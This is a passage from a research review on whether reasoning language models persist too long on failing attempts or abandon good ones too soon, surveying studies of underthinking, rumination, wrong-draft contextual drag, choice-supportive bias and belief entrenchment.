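Yang and colleagues varied the amount of unrelated reasoning they planted, from a tenth of a trace to a full one. The smaller models recovered less often as the planted text got longer. A sunk cost effect could produce this pattern, but the longer texts were also closer to a finished answer and gave the models more material about the wrong question to imitate.

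In *Learning from Peers*, the share of QwQ-32B's attempts that changed after receiving a differing summary from another attempt rose from 13% at 4,000 tokens to 18% at 8,000, then fell to 6% at 24,000. The model may have become more committed to its approach. However, the attempts still running at 24,000 tokens are a selected group, like the long waits in the restaurant experiments, and are probably on harder problems. The summaries available at that stage may also have been less useful.

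Chen and colleagues found that models escaped 16% to 20% of mistakes made in the first fifth of a trace, compared with 10% to 11% of those made in the last fifth. If accumulated work kept models from changing course, one might expect early mistakes to be harder to escape, because they leave the most room for further work to build on them. But early mistakes may also leave more opportunity to reconsider, so this isn't strong evidence against a sunk cost effect.

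Earlier text can lower a model's accuracy even when it contains no mistakes or wasted effort. In one condition, von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a correct chain of thought while preserving its content, and accuracy still fell. The paraphrases had removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models that continued from them were less likely to express doubt about their own work.

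## Do models stay too long on failing attempts or leave good ones too soon?

Reasoning models usually produce longer traces when they get a problem wrong than when they get it right. Much of this difference would appear even in a model that had no reluctance to quit, so length alone does not show that models stay too long on failing attempts. Researchers who followed failed traces step by step found that models dropped good ideas as well as pursuing hopeless ones.

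### People's failures and models' failures

Wang compared people with six open-weight reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, GLM-4.5-Air, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The data came from three earlier sets of tasks. H-ARC consists of visual puzzles solved by filling in a grid. INTUIT contains questions about physical and social situations described in a few sentences, and Cortes contains problems that require a two-way judgment about how things relate to each other.

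Harder problems take longer and fail more often, so simply comparing successes with failures would mostly measure difficulty. Wang therefore compared attempts at the same item. The table converts the estimates for people and models from logarithms into percentages.

| Task | People's successes, compared with their failures | Models' successes, compared with their failures | Gap between models and people in a joint analysis (log units) |
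|---|---|---|---|
| H-ARC | 27% longer | 24% shorter | −0.66 |
| INTUIT | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter | −0.41 |
| Cortes | 52% longer | 36% longer | −0.97 |

The H-ARC figure of −0.66 (95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50) means that the ratio of the length of successful attempts to that of failed ones was about half as large for models as for people. People who failed did not always give up early. They made a median of 16 edits to the grid in the quickest quarter of failed H-ARC attempts and 79 in the slowest quarter.

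On Cortes, the two analyses gave opposite results. When Wang analysed the models separately, their successful traces were longer than their failed ones, as with people, but the failed traces were longer when Wang analysed models and people together. The joint analysis estimates how long each item takes mainly from the human data, which are far more plentiful, so it may not fully correct for items that are hard specifically for models. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task. The H-ARC result is more reliable because its direction is the same in both analyses, although the models solved few of these puzzles (QwQ-32B failed 380 of 400).

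The failed traces also differed from successful ones of similar length. On H-ARC, they had about 0.43 more hedging expressions, such as "wait" or "hmm", per 1,000 characters. On Cortes, their rate of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher. Wang suggests that people sometimes stop because they judge that more work has little value, while models continue to treat further search as promising.

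### Why failed traces run long anyway

A model's failures can be much longer than its successes even if it gives its past work no weight. For example, a model might have a 20% chance of finding the answer in every block of 1,000 tokens, however long it has been working. It stops when it succeeds, and if it has found nothing after ten blocks, it guesses wrongly. This model solves 89% of problems, using about 3,800 tokens on average for those it solves and 10,000 for each one it fails. It isn't staying too long either, since halving its limit would cut its success rate to 67%.

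We should expect failed attempts to be longer in any process that stops when it finds an answer, because a search that finds nothing isn't cut short. Longer failures are therefore very weak evidence of a sunk cost effect. Ott and colleagues made a similar point about selection in animals' long waits.

People's failures were shorter than their successes, which is harder to explain with the model above. If that model had no token limit but a 10% chance of quitting in each block, its successes and failures would be equally long on average. The shorter human failures therefore suggest that some people quit early. But the data do not identify participants, so these could be people who made little effort on any puzzle rather than people who had correctly judged one to be hopeless.

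Each model also made only one attempt per puzzle, so the pooled comparison is between models that solved a puzzle and models that failed it, not between one model's successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. If a puzzle is easy for one model and hard for another, the second will tend to write more and fail more, even if neither stays too long on failing attempts.

Repeated sampling solves this second problem. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 50 times on each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. On several problems, accuracy rose with the length of the trace and then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found this pattern mainly in questions that a model solves some of the time. Length hardly mattered on easy questions, and the model failed at any length on the hardest ones. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to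 Stop Thinking?* (2026) cites a similar result for the 2025 AIME. For 72% of the problems with both right and wrong answers, the longer response was more likely to be wrong.

These comparisons show that length and failure are associated even among attempts at the same problem. They don't remove the stopping artefact, because a model that stops when it finds an answer will still have longer failures than successes across repeated attempts at the same problem. We can also infer little from the length of a failed trace about when the reasoning first went wrong. In the cases *Re²* examined, long responses typically contained a critical mistake near the start.

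Wang proposes an experiment that would address both problems. Researchers would run the same model on the same item many times with randomly assigned token budgets, and elicit an answer in the same way whether the reasoning ended or the budget ran out. If accuracy rises with the budget, the extra reasoning helps on average, even though some long attempts still fail. If accuracy levels off while the traces keep growing, the model is continuing to reason after it has stopped benefiting.

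Marjanović and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, by cutting it off at various token limits and making it answer. Without a limit it wrote 1,388 tokens on average, and they could remove nearly half of its output with little loss of accuracy. On problems this easy, though, much of the surplus is probably the model rechecking an answer it already has rather than persisting with a failing approach.

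### What extra effort buys

In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, the same harder customer-service, programming and tool-use tasks at four reasoning-effort settings: None, Low, High and Max. The settings are not fixed token budgets, but they change how much a model reasons about a given task.

Going from Low to High used 0.99 million more tokens and raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%. Going from High to Max used another 0.80 million but did not measurably improve the success rate. Of those additional 0.80 million tokens, 81% went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same, and only 12% went to tasks that the model failed at High and solved at Max.

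This levelling off would count as continuing too long in Wang's experiment, at least at the top setting. To see what the extra reasoning contained, Zeng and colleagues had another model mark text that an agent could have left out. They separated plain waste, such as repeating known information, from detours, meaning exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but proved unnecessary. As effort rose, detours generally made up a smaller share of the marked text and restatement a larger one, so the model was not using its larger allowance mainly on wrong approaches. Even at Max, the judging model rated 66% of the reasoning as useful.

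Another test comes closer to showing persistence in a failing course. When the researchers cut off internet access, agents often kept trying to install software or looked for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. Each retry seemed reasonable by itself, so the judge did not mark it as waste, and the measured share of waste fell while total output rose. The agents received clear negative feedback, and under the stopping rule they should have quit once the task became impossible. But the test did not vary how many retries an agent had already made, so it can't show that earlier retries caused later ones.

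### Leaving good ideas too soon

A long failed trace can also come from leaving a good attempt too soon. Marjanović and colleagues offer two explanations for DeepSeek-R1's long failures. The model may follow a wrong path and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right solution, decide that it is wrong and end with another answer. Trace length alone can't distinguish the two.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, gave the name underthinking to leaving a promising line of reasoning before working it through. They studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, on hard mathematics and science questions. When the models answered 2024 AIME questions incorrectly, they used 225% more tokens and switched ideas 418% more often than when they answered correctly.

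Frequent switching might just mean the model has no good idea. To check, the researchers split each trace where the model changed its approach, and had two other models judge whether each idea could have led to the correct answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one idea that passed.

Errors by the judges could account for much of that figure. In a test on 90 examples, the judges wrongly passed about 18% of the bad ideas. If such errors are independent, a trace with seven ideas, all of them bad, has a 75% chance of containing at least one that passes, and failed traces on hard problems often contain more than seven. The judges also saw the correct answer, which makes it easier to see promise in an idea that the model had no good reason to prefer.

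The underthinking score has the same weakness, because it depends on where the first good idea appears. For each wrong response, it is the share of tokens that come after that idea:

underthinking score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first good idea) ÷ (all tokens in the response)

In one example, the first idea was good and ended at token 411 of a 7,681-token response, which gives a score of about 0.95. A response with no good idea scores zero. Wrong answers to the 2024 AIME averaged 0.65 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 0.37 for DeepSeek-R1. On the hardest problems in another mathematics set, the averages were 0.58 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 0.65 for DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model, did not consistently underthink less.

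Better evidence comes from discouraging the switches. Wang and colleagues lowered the model's score for words such as "alternatively" by 3 units during the first 600 tokens of each new idea. This divides the odds of choosing such a word by about 20. QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although its use of these words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response. Some switches were evidently premature, but most of DeepSeek-R1's switches seem to have done little harm, or about as much good as harm.

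Later work makes the same distinction. *SmartSwitch* (2025) describes switching as a way to leave unproductive paths and treats only hasty switches as a problem. *SteadyThought* (2026) criticizes methods that suppress all switches and tries to discourage only the unnecessary ones. Doing that well requires knowing which abandoned ideas would have worked.

### Going over the same ideas

A model can also keep returning to an idea without completing it or giving it up, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. They found that DeepSeek-R1 typically breaks the problem down, reaches a first answer and then reconsiders it in a series of cycles. In some cycles the model follows a new approach to the end, while in others it drops a new approach almost at once or goes back over an earlier one.

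One problem is to count the ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them must sit together. DeepSeek-R1 treated the three as a single block and got 720, the correct answer. It then tried fixing one person's seat and got 240. It kept comparing the two methods, getting 240 again in its thirteenth cycle and 480 in its twentieth. The second method missed two-thirds of the arrangements because it required the fixed person to sit in the middle of the three. Checking why this method gave fewer arrangements could have shown early on which answer was right.

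The researchers measured rumination by how often a trace repeated sequences of five words. Repetition increased with problem difficulty and was higher in wrong answers. Rumination may cause errors, or a model may repeat itself when it is already stuck. Neither explanation requires a sunk cost effect, since a model can return to an old idea because that idea is in its prefix and the model has no better one.

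### Following the search step by step

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used puzzles for which a program can determine exactly whether an abandoned idea would have worked, which nobody can do for most mathematics problems. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the model works out which person lives in which house from a list of clues. In the 24 Game, it uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers, and in PlanBench, it plans a series of actions, such as moving blocks into a required stack.

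The researchers had a language model label what each step of a trace does, such as deriving a result, making an assumption or rejecting one. A program then arranged the steps into a tree of possibilities and checked at each point whether a correct solution could still be reached. A branch from which none can be reached is a dead end. Their main results cover 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B.

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
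|---|---|---|---|
| Traces that abandon a branch that could still succeed | 44% | 60% | 38% |
| Share of those abandonments after which the model returns | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| Failing traces that had already held a complete correct solution | 17% | 31% | 15% |
| Share of tokens in dead ends, traces that reached an answer | 25% | 32% | 50% |
| Share of tokens in dead ends, traces that ran out of tokens | 58% | 46% | 65% |

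The model often left good branches too soon. In one 24 Game puzzle with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, it considered making 2 and multiplying it by 12. It couldn't make 2 from 1 and 7 alone, so it moved on to 12 − 8, although 8 − 7 + 1 would have worked. Leaving a good branch mostly wasted tokens, and the work elsewhere that followed typically took up about a fifth of the trace. Traces with an abandoned good branch were not reliably more likely to end in a wrong answer, because the model usually came back or found another route.

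Leaving a finished solution was more serious. In the 24 Game, 54% of the failing traces that had found a correct solution gave a wrong answer, and 34% ran out of tokens. On PlanBench, 77% of such traces gave a wrong plan. But most traces that kept searching after finding a solution did eventually give it. Some of the failures also reflect a tight token limit. The model had only 8,192 tokens on ZebraLogic and the 24 Game, and about two-thirds of the ZebraLogic traces that failed after finding a solution ran out before answering.

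The same model also used many tokens on branches that could not succeed. On ZebraLogic questions that it sometimes completed, the typical trace that ran out of tokens had used 5,065 in dead ends, compared with 2,588 for a trace that reached an answer. These figures exclude steps that the researchers had already classed as another fault, such as an invalid deduction. Much of this work was therefore sensible reasoning from a starting point that the model had not recognised as hopeless.

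The model returned to 23% of dead ends after leaving them, but these return visits accounted for only about 16% of all dead-end tokens. In 78% of the return visits, the model had never ruled the branch out. In the others, it resumed work on a branch it had rejected, usually with no statement that it was reopening the branch. This is perhaps the closest thing in these traces to ignoring negative feedback. But in the 24 Game the rejection was typically 79 steps back, so the model may have lost track of it.

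Plain repetition used fewer tokens than DeepSeek-R1's tendency to revisit earlier reasoning might suggest. Steps that re-derived a result and steps that repeated a check each took about 1% of tokens. Repeating a check changed the verdict less than 5% of the time.

The tree also helps explain why penalising words such as "alternatively" had modest benefits. About half of the switches marked by such words were exits from dead ends, so a general penalty would discourage good exits about as often as other switches. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that, across ten models, the share of steps in abandoned branches predicted errors better than trace length did, and that deleting failed branches raised accuracy. A failed path may therefore continue to do harm after the model abandons it, while its text remains in the prefix.

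Li and colleagues' method works only on puzzles with a finite search, and they developed and tested it on a single family of models. The program checks each branch exactly, but its result is reliable only if another model has interpreted the step correctly. Four human reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps flagged as underthinking, partly because the text rarely shows whether an abandoned branch could have worked. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but there is much less doubt that the same model makes both kinds of mistake.

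### Could one fault produce both?

A model that misjudges its chances of success will abandon some good attempts and continue some failing ones, even if it has no bias toward continuing or restarting. In the earlier worked example with 8,000 tokens left, finishing a sound attempt succeeded 80% of the time, finishing a derailed one 10%, and restarting 60%, so it was best to finish sound attempts and restart derailed ones. Suppose that half of the attempts are sound and that the model follows this policy but misclassifies a quarter of each kind. It will then abandon a quarter of its sound attempts and finish a quarter of its derailed ones.

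This model succeeds 61% of the time, compared with 70% if it judged every attempt correctly. A penalty that halved all its restarts would also halve the number of sound attempts it abandoned, but its success rate would fall to 53% because it would finish many more derailed ones. A model that makes both mistakes needs to judge its attempts more accurately, and making it more or less persistent across the board can lower its success rate.

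Qwen3-8B's traces fit this explanation fairly well. When the model derived something that contradicted its earlier results, it never checked the step in 40% to 59% of cases, depending on the task. When it did check, it wrongly approved the step 89% of the time on ZebraLogic, 57% in the 24 Game and 49% on PlanBench. It therefore continued on paths whose errors it had not detected. It also rejected good branches for false reasons and returned to them only 21% of the time on ZebraLogic, 18% in the 24 Game and 1.5% on PlanBench.

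But Qwen3-8B often seems to have moved on without evaluating its current path, perhaps because training had made "alternatively" a likely next word. When it abandoned a good branch in the 24 Game, it usually had not judged whether the branch could work. When it moved on from a complete correct solution, it had labeled that solution wrong in less than 1% of cases. This differs from Marjanović and colleagues' suggestion that DeepSeek-R1 rejects its correct solutions, but the models and tasks also differ.

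Poor estimation and this failure to estimate at all could explain most of the persistence in these studies without a sunk cost effect. There could still be such an effect, since a model could misjudge its prospects and also give weight to past work. The past-investment test could distinguish poor estimation from a sunk cost effect, as long as the attempts it compares look equally promising to the model.

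## Is it the past effort that holds a model to a path, or only the text in front of it?

The prefix of a failing attempt records the work done so far, but it also contains other things that could keep a model on the path. There are at least four possible causes:

- Effort: the model stays because it has already put a lot of work into the path.
- Content: the prefix contains names, claims and unfinished steps that suggest what to write next.
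- Length: a long context makes the model worse at finding alternatives, whatever the context contains.
- Ownership: the model favours a choice because it made that choice itself.

Sticking with a failing path would be a sunk cost effect only if past effort caused the model to persist. Favouring an earlier choice because it was the model's own is different, because the model could do that even if the choice had taken no work.

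### A search agent with a fabricated past

The search experiment by Xiao and Yu comes closest to separating these causes. They wrote a program to generate 200 small fictional worlds, each a collection of 19 to 29 very short documents. Because the people and organisations were invented, a model couldn't answer from memory.

One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. Four documents connect the curator to a delegation, the delegation to its leader Dagny Hollman, Hollman to a new organisation in the town of Harrowgate, and that organisation to its name, Cobalt Laboratories, which is the answer. A separate trail leads from the organising committee to Ilsa Kalvane and then to Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

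Each agent could make 12 calls, either to search the collection or to open a document. Before it began, Xiao and Yu added 0, 2, 5 or 10 fabricated steps along the dead-end trail to its context, formatted as its own earlier searches and their results. These steps didn't count towards the 12 calls. The researchers then prompted the agent to "continue your investigation from where you left off". They counted the agent as having switched if at least one new search returned mostly documents from the productive route.

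For comparison, other runs began with the neutral history of similar length, whose ten searches found only irrelevant documents from the same world.

With no history, all nine models switched every time. The table shows how often they switched after each ten-step history.

| Model | Neutral history | Dead-end history | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 87% | 23.5% | 63.5 |
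| GLM-5 | 100% | 82.6% | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 85% | 15.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 92% | 8.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 95% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 96.4% | 3.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.0 |

The length of the history explains little of the drop in switching. Qwen3-Next's switching fell by 76.5 points, from 100% with no history to 23.5% after the dead end. The neutral history alone lowered it by 13 points, so about a sixth of the drop would have come with any history of that length. The other 63.5 points came from something specific to the dead end. For the other seven affected models, the neutral history made no difference, so the whole drop was specific to the dead end.

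Most of these models came out in 2026, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones. A tenth model, Claude Fable 5, has no result because its safety filter blocked the fabricated histories. Qwen3-Next, by far the most affected, is older, and the version tested was not a reasoning model. The other models showed a real but modest effect. Opus 5, for example, failed to switch in 30 of 200 worlds.

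### Effort or a trail of names?

The dead-end history records more effort on one path, but it also supplies better leads. An agent that reads about Ilsa Kalvane and the organising committee has an obvious next search. The neutral history also contains names, but nothing in it connects them to the question. An agent that gave past effort no weight might still follow the Kalvane lead because it looked relevant.

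The instruction to continue from where the agent left off adds to this problem. After a dead-end history, the most literal way to obey it is to stay on the same path, while a neutral history has no such path.

The agents counted as not switching also include any that answered at once, without another search, so not all of them persisted. The question asks for an organisation and the dead end leads to one, so some agents may have mistaken it for the answer, which would be an error rather than escalation.

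If past effort kept agents on a failing path, they should switch less often after ten dead-end steps than after two. Qwen3-Next's switching had already dropped sharply after two steps. In the other models, switching declined only slightly or not at all as the history grew to ten steps. This counts against a strong effect of effort, but the comparison is confounded because a longer history also gives the agent more evidence that the path is failing. A better test would compare two histories containing the same dead-end documents, one in which the agent found them in two searches and one in which it took ten.

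Xiao and Yu tested ownership separately, by presenting the dead-end steps as either the agent's own notes or a previous assistant's. They detected no difference in how often any of the ten models, now including Fable 5, switched paths. For eight of the models, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often when the notes were presented as a previous assistant's, the opposite of an ownership effect, but this could easily be chance.

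The test probably could not reveal an ownership effect in some models. The margins of error for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol match what we would see if every run had switched under both descriptions. If every run did switch, the dead end that kept Opus 5 from switching in 15% of worlds had no such effect when it was presented as notes. The format of the history may therefore matter more than its stated author.

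In one exploratory condition, the agents did the work themselves. The search tool favoured dead-end documents for the first five searches and then returned to normal. Many runs ended before a sixth search. In the runs that reached it, nine of the ten models switched 78% to 99% of the time, and Haiku 4.5 switched 49% of the time.

Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of the 25 runs that got that far (96%), compared with 23.5% after ten fabricated steps. This suggests that the fabricated history may greatly exaggerate how firmly the model sticks to work it has really done. But those 25 runs are a small, selected group out of 200, because in the other 175 the agent stopped before it could show whether it would switch. Stopping early can be a serious mistake, but it isn't escalation, because the agent puts no more work into the failing path. This condition also had no neutral comparison, and the five rigged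 searches used up calls that the agent could have made on the productive route.

### Wrong drafts from other models

A failed attempt can influence a model that put no effort into it. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions. A few strong open-weight models had written these solutions, so in most cases the tested model was reading another model's work. The prompt told each model to check the solutions before solving the problem itself.

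Accuracy on mathematics usually fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in the open-weight models, and sometimes by much more. On ten problems from the 2024 AIME, a single wrong draft cut GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%. The strongest models were much less affected. GPT-5 fell from 88.8% to 88.1% on the same problems, and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. Newer models have replaced both, so this result gives little reason to expect large effects in the best current models.

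The researchers also measured how closely the models' solutions resembled the drafts. For the 24 Game, they represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote from scratch, so the draft influenced the structure of the new attempts and didn't merely distract the models.

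Length is again a poor explanation, because correct drafts generally improved accuracy. Accuracy still fell on most tasks when the prompt stated that the drafts were wrong, so missing that information doesn't fully explain the drop either. When the models identified the drafts as wrong themselves, Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than they had without a draft, while GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its normal accuracy.

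The models showed this behaviour even though they had not written the failed draft themselves, so a failed path can shape the next attempt through its content alone. If a model had written the draft, the same behaviour might have looked like escalation of commitment despite clear negative feedback.

### Does a model defend its own answer?

Ownership has a clearer effect in a simpler task. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. In a second message, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice, supposedly from another language model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank. The model then gave a final answer.

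Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see that answer and in 32.5% when it could not. With blank advice, it never changed a visible answer. With opposing advice, it changed 39.2% of visible answers and 85% of hidden ones. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option once they have chosen it.

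Part of the gap may come from random sampling. A model that gives its preferred answer a probability of 80% will choose the other one in 20% of fresh draws, even without changing its opinion. Seeing the first answer can remove this randomness, so the 32.5% doesn't show how often the model reconsidered. But sampling can't explain the change in the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities of the possible answers. Seeing the first answer raised confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although that answer contained no new evidence.

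The same model gave too much weight to disagreement. When the first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, on average, while supporting advice moved it only about 1.1 times as far. Suppose the model is 80% confident in an answer, and a source that is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it only about 37% confident, and it would switch answers.

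This is almost the reverse of escalation. A model can keep its answer when nobody objects and still give it up too easily when someone does.

The first of three follow-up experiments on what causes the choice-supportive bias tested whether the model was simply copying its earlier answer. The model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted errors but only 8.8% of its real answers, so it was not just copying. But it kept about a quarter of these obvious errors, so copying could still have played some part.

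The second experiment tested whether the model gives more weight to any text in its prompt than to what it learned in training. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so all the relevant information was there. The bias remained. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

In the third experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model, and the bias disappeared. The model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones, which was not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model favours an answer only when it is its own. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a good reason to give its answer less weight. The experiment would be more convincing if the prompt had described the model's own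 accuracy in the same way.

Past effort is an unlikely explanation, because Gemma's first answer was a single letter with no written reasoning behind it. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o also showed the bias, as did o1-preview, an early reasoning model that the researchers tested on fewer questions. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the exact rates are of little use as estimates for current models.

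### Labels and real authorship

An experimenter can also suggest ownership by moving text within a conversation. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, it has the necessary knowledge but doesn't use it. Tsui calls this a blind spot and measures it as

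blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

For example, accuracies of 20% and 60% give a blind spot of about 67%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models not trained to reason at length. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B correctly answered 91.6% of a set of school arithmetic problems when the error was in its own reply and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. This difference between the two kinds of model makes it risky to generalise from ordinary chat models to reasoning models.

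The models had not made these errors themselves, so Tsui attributes the blind spot to the text's role in the conversation rather than to who wrote it. The effect was much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Real authorship may still have effects that a fabricated history doesn't reproduce. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that stating who had written something changed models' ratings of it very little, but models often rated work more favourably when they had just produced it themselves. The absence of an ownership effect in the search experiment is therefore mainly evidence about authorship labels, and weaker evidence about how a model treats a proof it has spent thousands of tokens writing.

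### Do opinions harden as a model reasons?

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for commitment by testing whether a model's current opinion predicts how that opinion will change. A rational reasoner's opinion should not, because if you expect to be 90% confident after another hour of thought, you already have reason to be 90% confident now. Statisticians call this unpredictability the martingale property.

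The researchers estimated the belief expressed at each step of a chain of thought, as a probability between 0 and 1. They then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = intercept + slope × current belief

The slope is the Martingale Score. If it is zero, the current belief doesn't predict the change. A positive slope means high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones. With a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of −0.05, for example, a belief of 80% rises by 3 percentage points and a belief of 20% falls by 3, so both become more extreme, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a negative slope, beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

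Six models reasoned step by step to predict real events, judge contested opinions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, and decide whether a conference should accept a research paper. Each model did each task with no special instruction, with an instruction to be critical of its own opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for its existing belief. The slope was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instruction. The table gives the average slope across the six models.

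| Instruction | Forecasting | Contested opinions | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Be critical | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Argue for the existing belief | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.00 |

These effects are per reasoning step, so they could add up over a long trace. The instructions worked as expected in forecasting but made little difference to contested opinions. All three negative slopes came from paper decisions with the instruction to argue for the existing belief, which is odd because that instruction should produce the most entrenchment.

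With no special instruction, the models' averages across the three tasks ranged from 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o to 0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When He and colleagues analysed all the conditions together, only DeepSeek-R1 clearly differed from the other models, showing less entrenchment. It was the only reasoning model among the six, and the researchers did not study such models systematically. All six are now well behind the best available models.

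In forecasting, predictions were less accurate in conditions with larger scores, which is some evidence that the score measures a real fault. The researchers found no such relationship for paper decisions.

The main weakness is the measure of belief. GPT-4o read each chain of thought and assigned a probability after every step. But it was instructed to give its own assessment as an independent observer, not to estimate the probability that the reasoning model seemed to hold. The score may therefore partly reflect how the argument affected GPT-4o's own judgment.

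Random errors in these ratings would tend to hide entrenchment. If GPT-4o rates one step too high, its next rating will probably be lower, which pushes the slope down. But a systematic error could make entrenchment appear where there is none. Suppose one model argues steadily for a claim and another against it, and neither changes its opinion. As GPT-4o reads more of the same argument, its rating of the first might rise from 70% to 72% and of the second fall from 30% to 28%. The slope would be 0.04 ÷ 0.40, or 0.1, as large as the average for contested opinions.

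He and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of two people and three other models, and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88. This makes it less likely that the ratings are peculiar to GPT-4o, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the human raters did the same task and may also have been persuaded by the arguments.

Even with a perfect measure of belief, the score would not show a sunk cost effect, because it relates changes in belief to the current belief, not to the amount of work already done. A model could become more certain at every step even if the number of tokens it had used had no effect on its certainty.

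### Commitment without counting costs

The simplest explanation for much of this evidence is that language models learn to produce text that fits what came before. In most writing, the sentences after a claim are consistent with it, so a model trained to predict such text will tend to produce text consistent with the claim, even when the claim is false.

Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest that wrong drafts do harm because models learn in early training to rely on coherent text in their context, which helps when the text is right. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues' models did better when their reasoning resumed from a point before the wrong commitment, since the wrong text was no longer in their context.

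This mechanism can produce commitment that grows with the length of an attempt. Suppose that in 90% of the texts a model learns from, the writer keeps the initial approach to the end. In the other 10%, the writer has a 20% chance of dropping it in each paragraph. At the start, a model that predicts these texts perfectly has a 2% chance (0.10 × 0.20) of dropping the approach in the next paragraph.

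Only about 11% of the texts that eventually change course would keep the same approach for ten paragraphs. After ten such paragraphs, the chance that this text will eventually change course has therefore fallen from 10% to about 1.2%, and the chance that it will do so in the next paragraph is only about 0.24%. The model has become about eight times less likely to change course, although nothing in the calculation represents effort or waste. The same kind of selection misled the researcher by producing an apparent sunk cost effect in Ott and colleagues' simulated animals, but here it would change what the model does.

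A model that worked like this could pass the past-investment test. Its behaviour would resemble a sunk cost effect, but the pattern in its text would cause it. The same mechanism could explain an ownership effect. In conversations, people tend to stand by their own statements more than other people's, so a model could learn to treat text in its own replies differently without having anything like pride.

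One way to distinguish effort from content is to change only the past investment described in the text, as Bose did with project descriptions. For a chain of thought, researchers could take a model's own failed attempt and prepare a long and a short version with the same claims, unfinished step and success rate when continued. If the model stayed on the path more often when given the long version, the amount of recorded work would matter beyond the claims. Researchers would also need a version padded with irrelevant text to rule out an effect of length alone.

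## Does ordinary training teach models to persist?

A language model learns to predict text before it learns to reason, and this may already make it tend to continue what it has begun. Later training could strengthen or break that habit. The usual reward encourages a model to keep working on a problem until it runs out of tokens, but not to stick with an approach because of the work already done on it.

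This later training usually has two stages. In the first, called imitation or supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions token by token. The second is reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that went through both stages twice, starting with imitation of thousands of worked examples. An experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, skipped imitation and was trained with reinforcement learning alone. On reasoning problems, it earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for following the required format.

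### How the reward compares attempts

DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and scores each against the others. The score is called the advantage:

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are for all rewards in its group. Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

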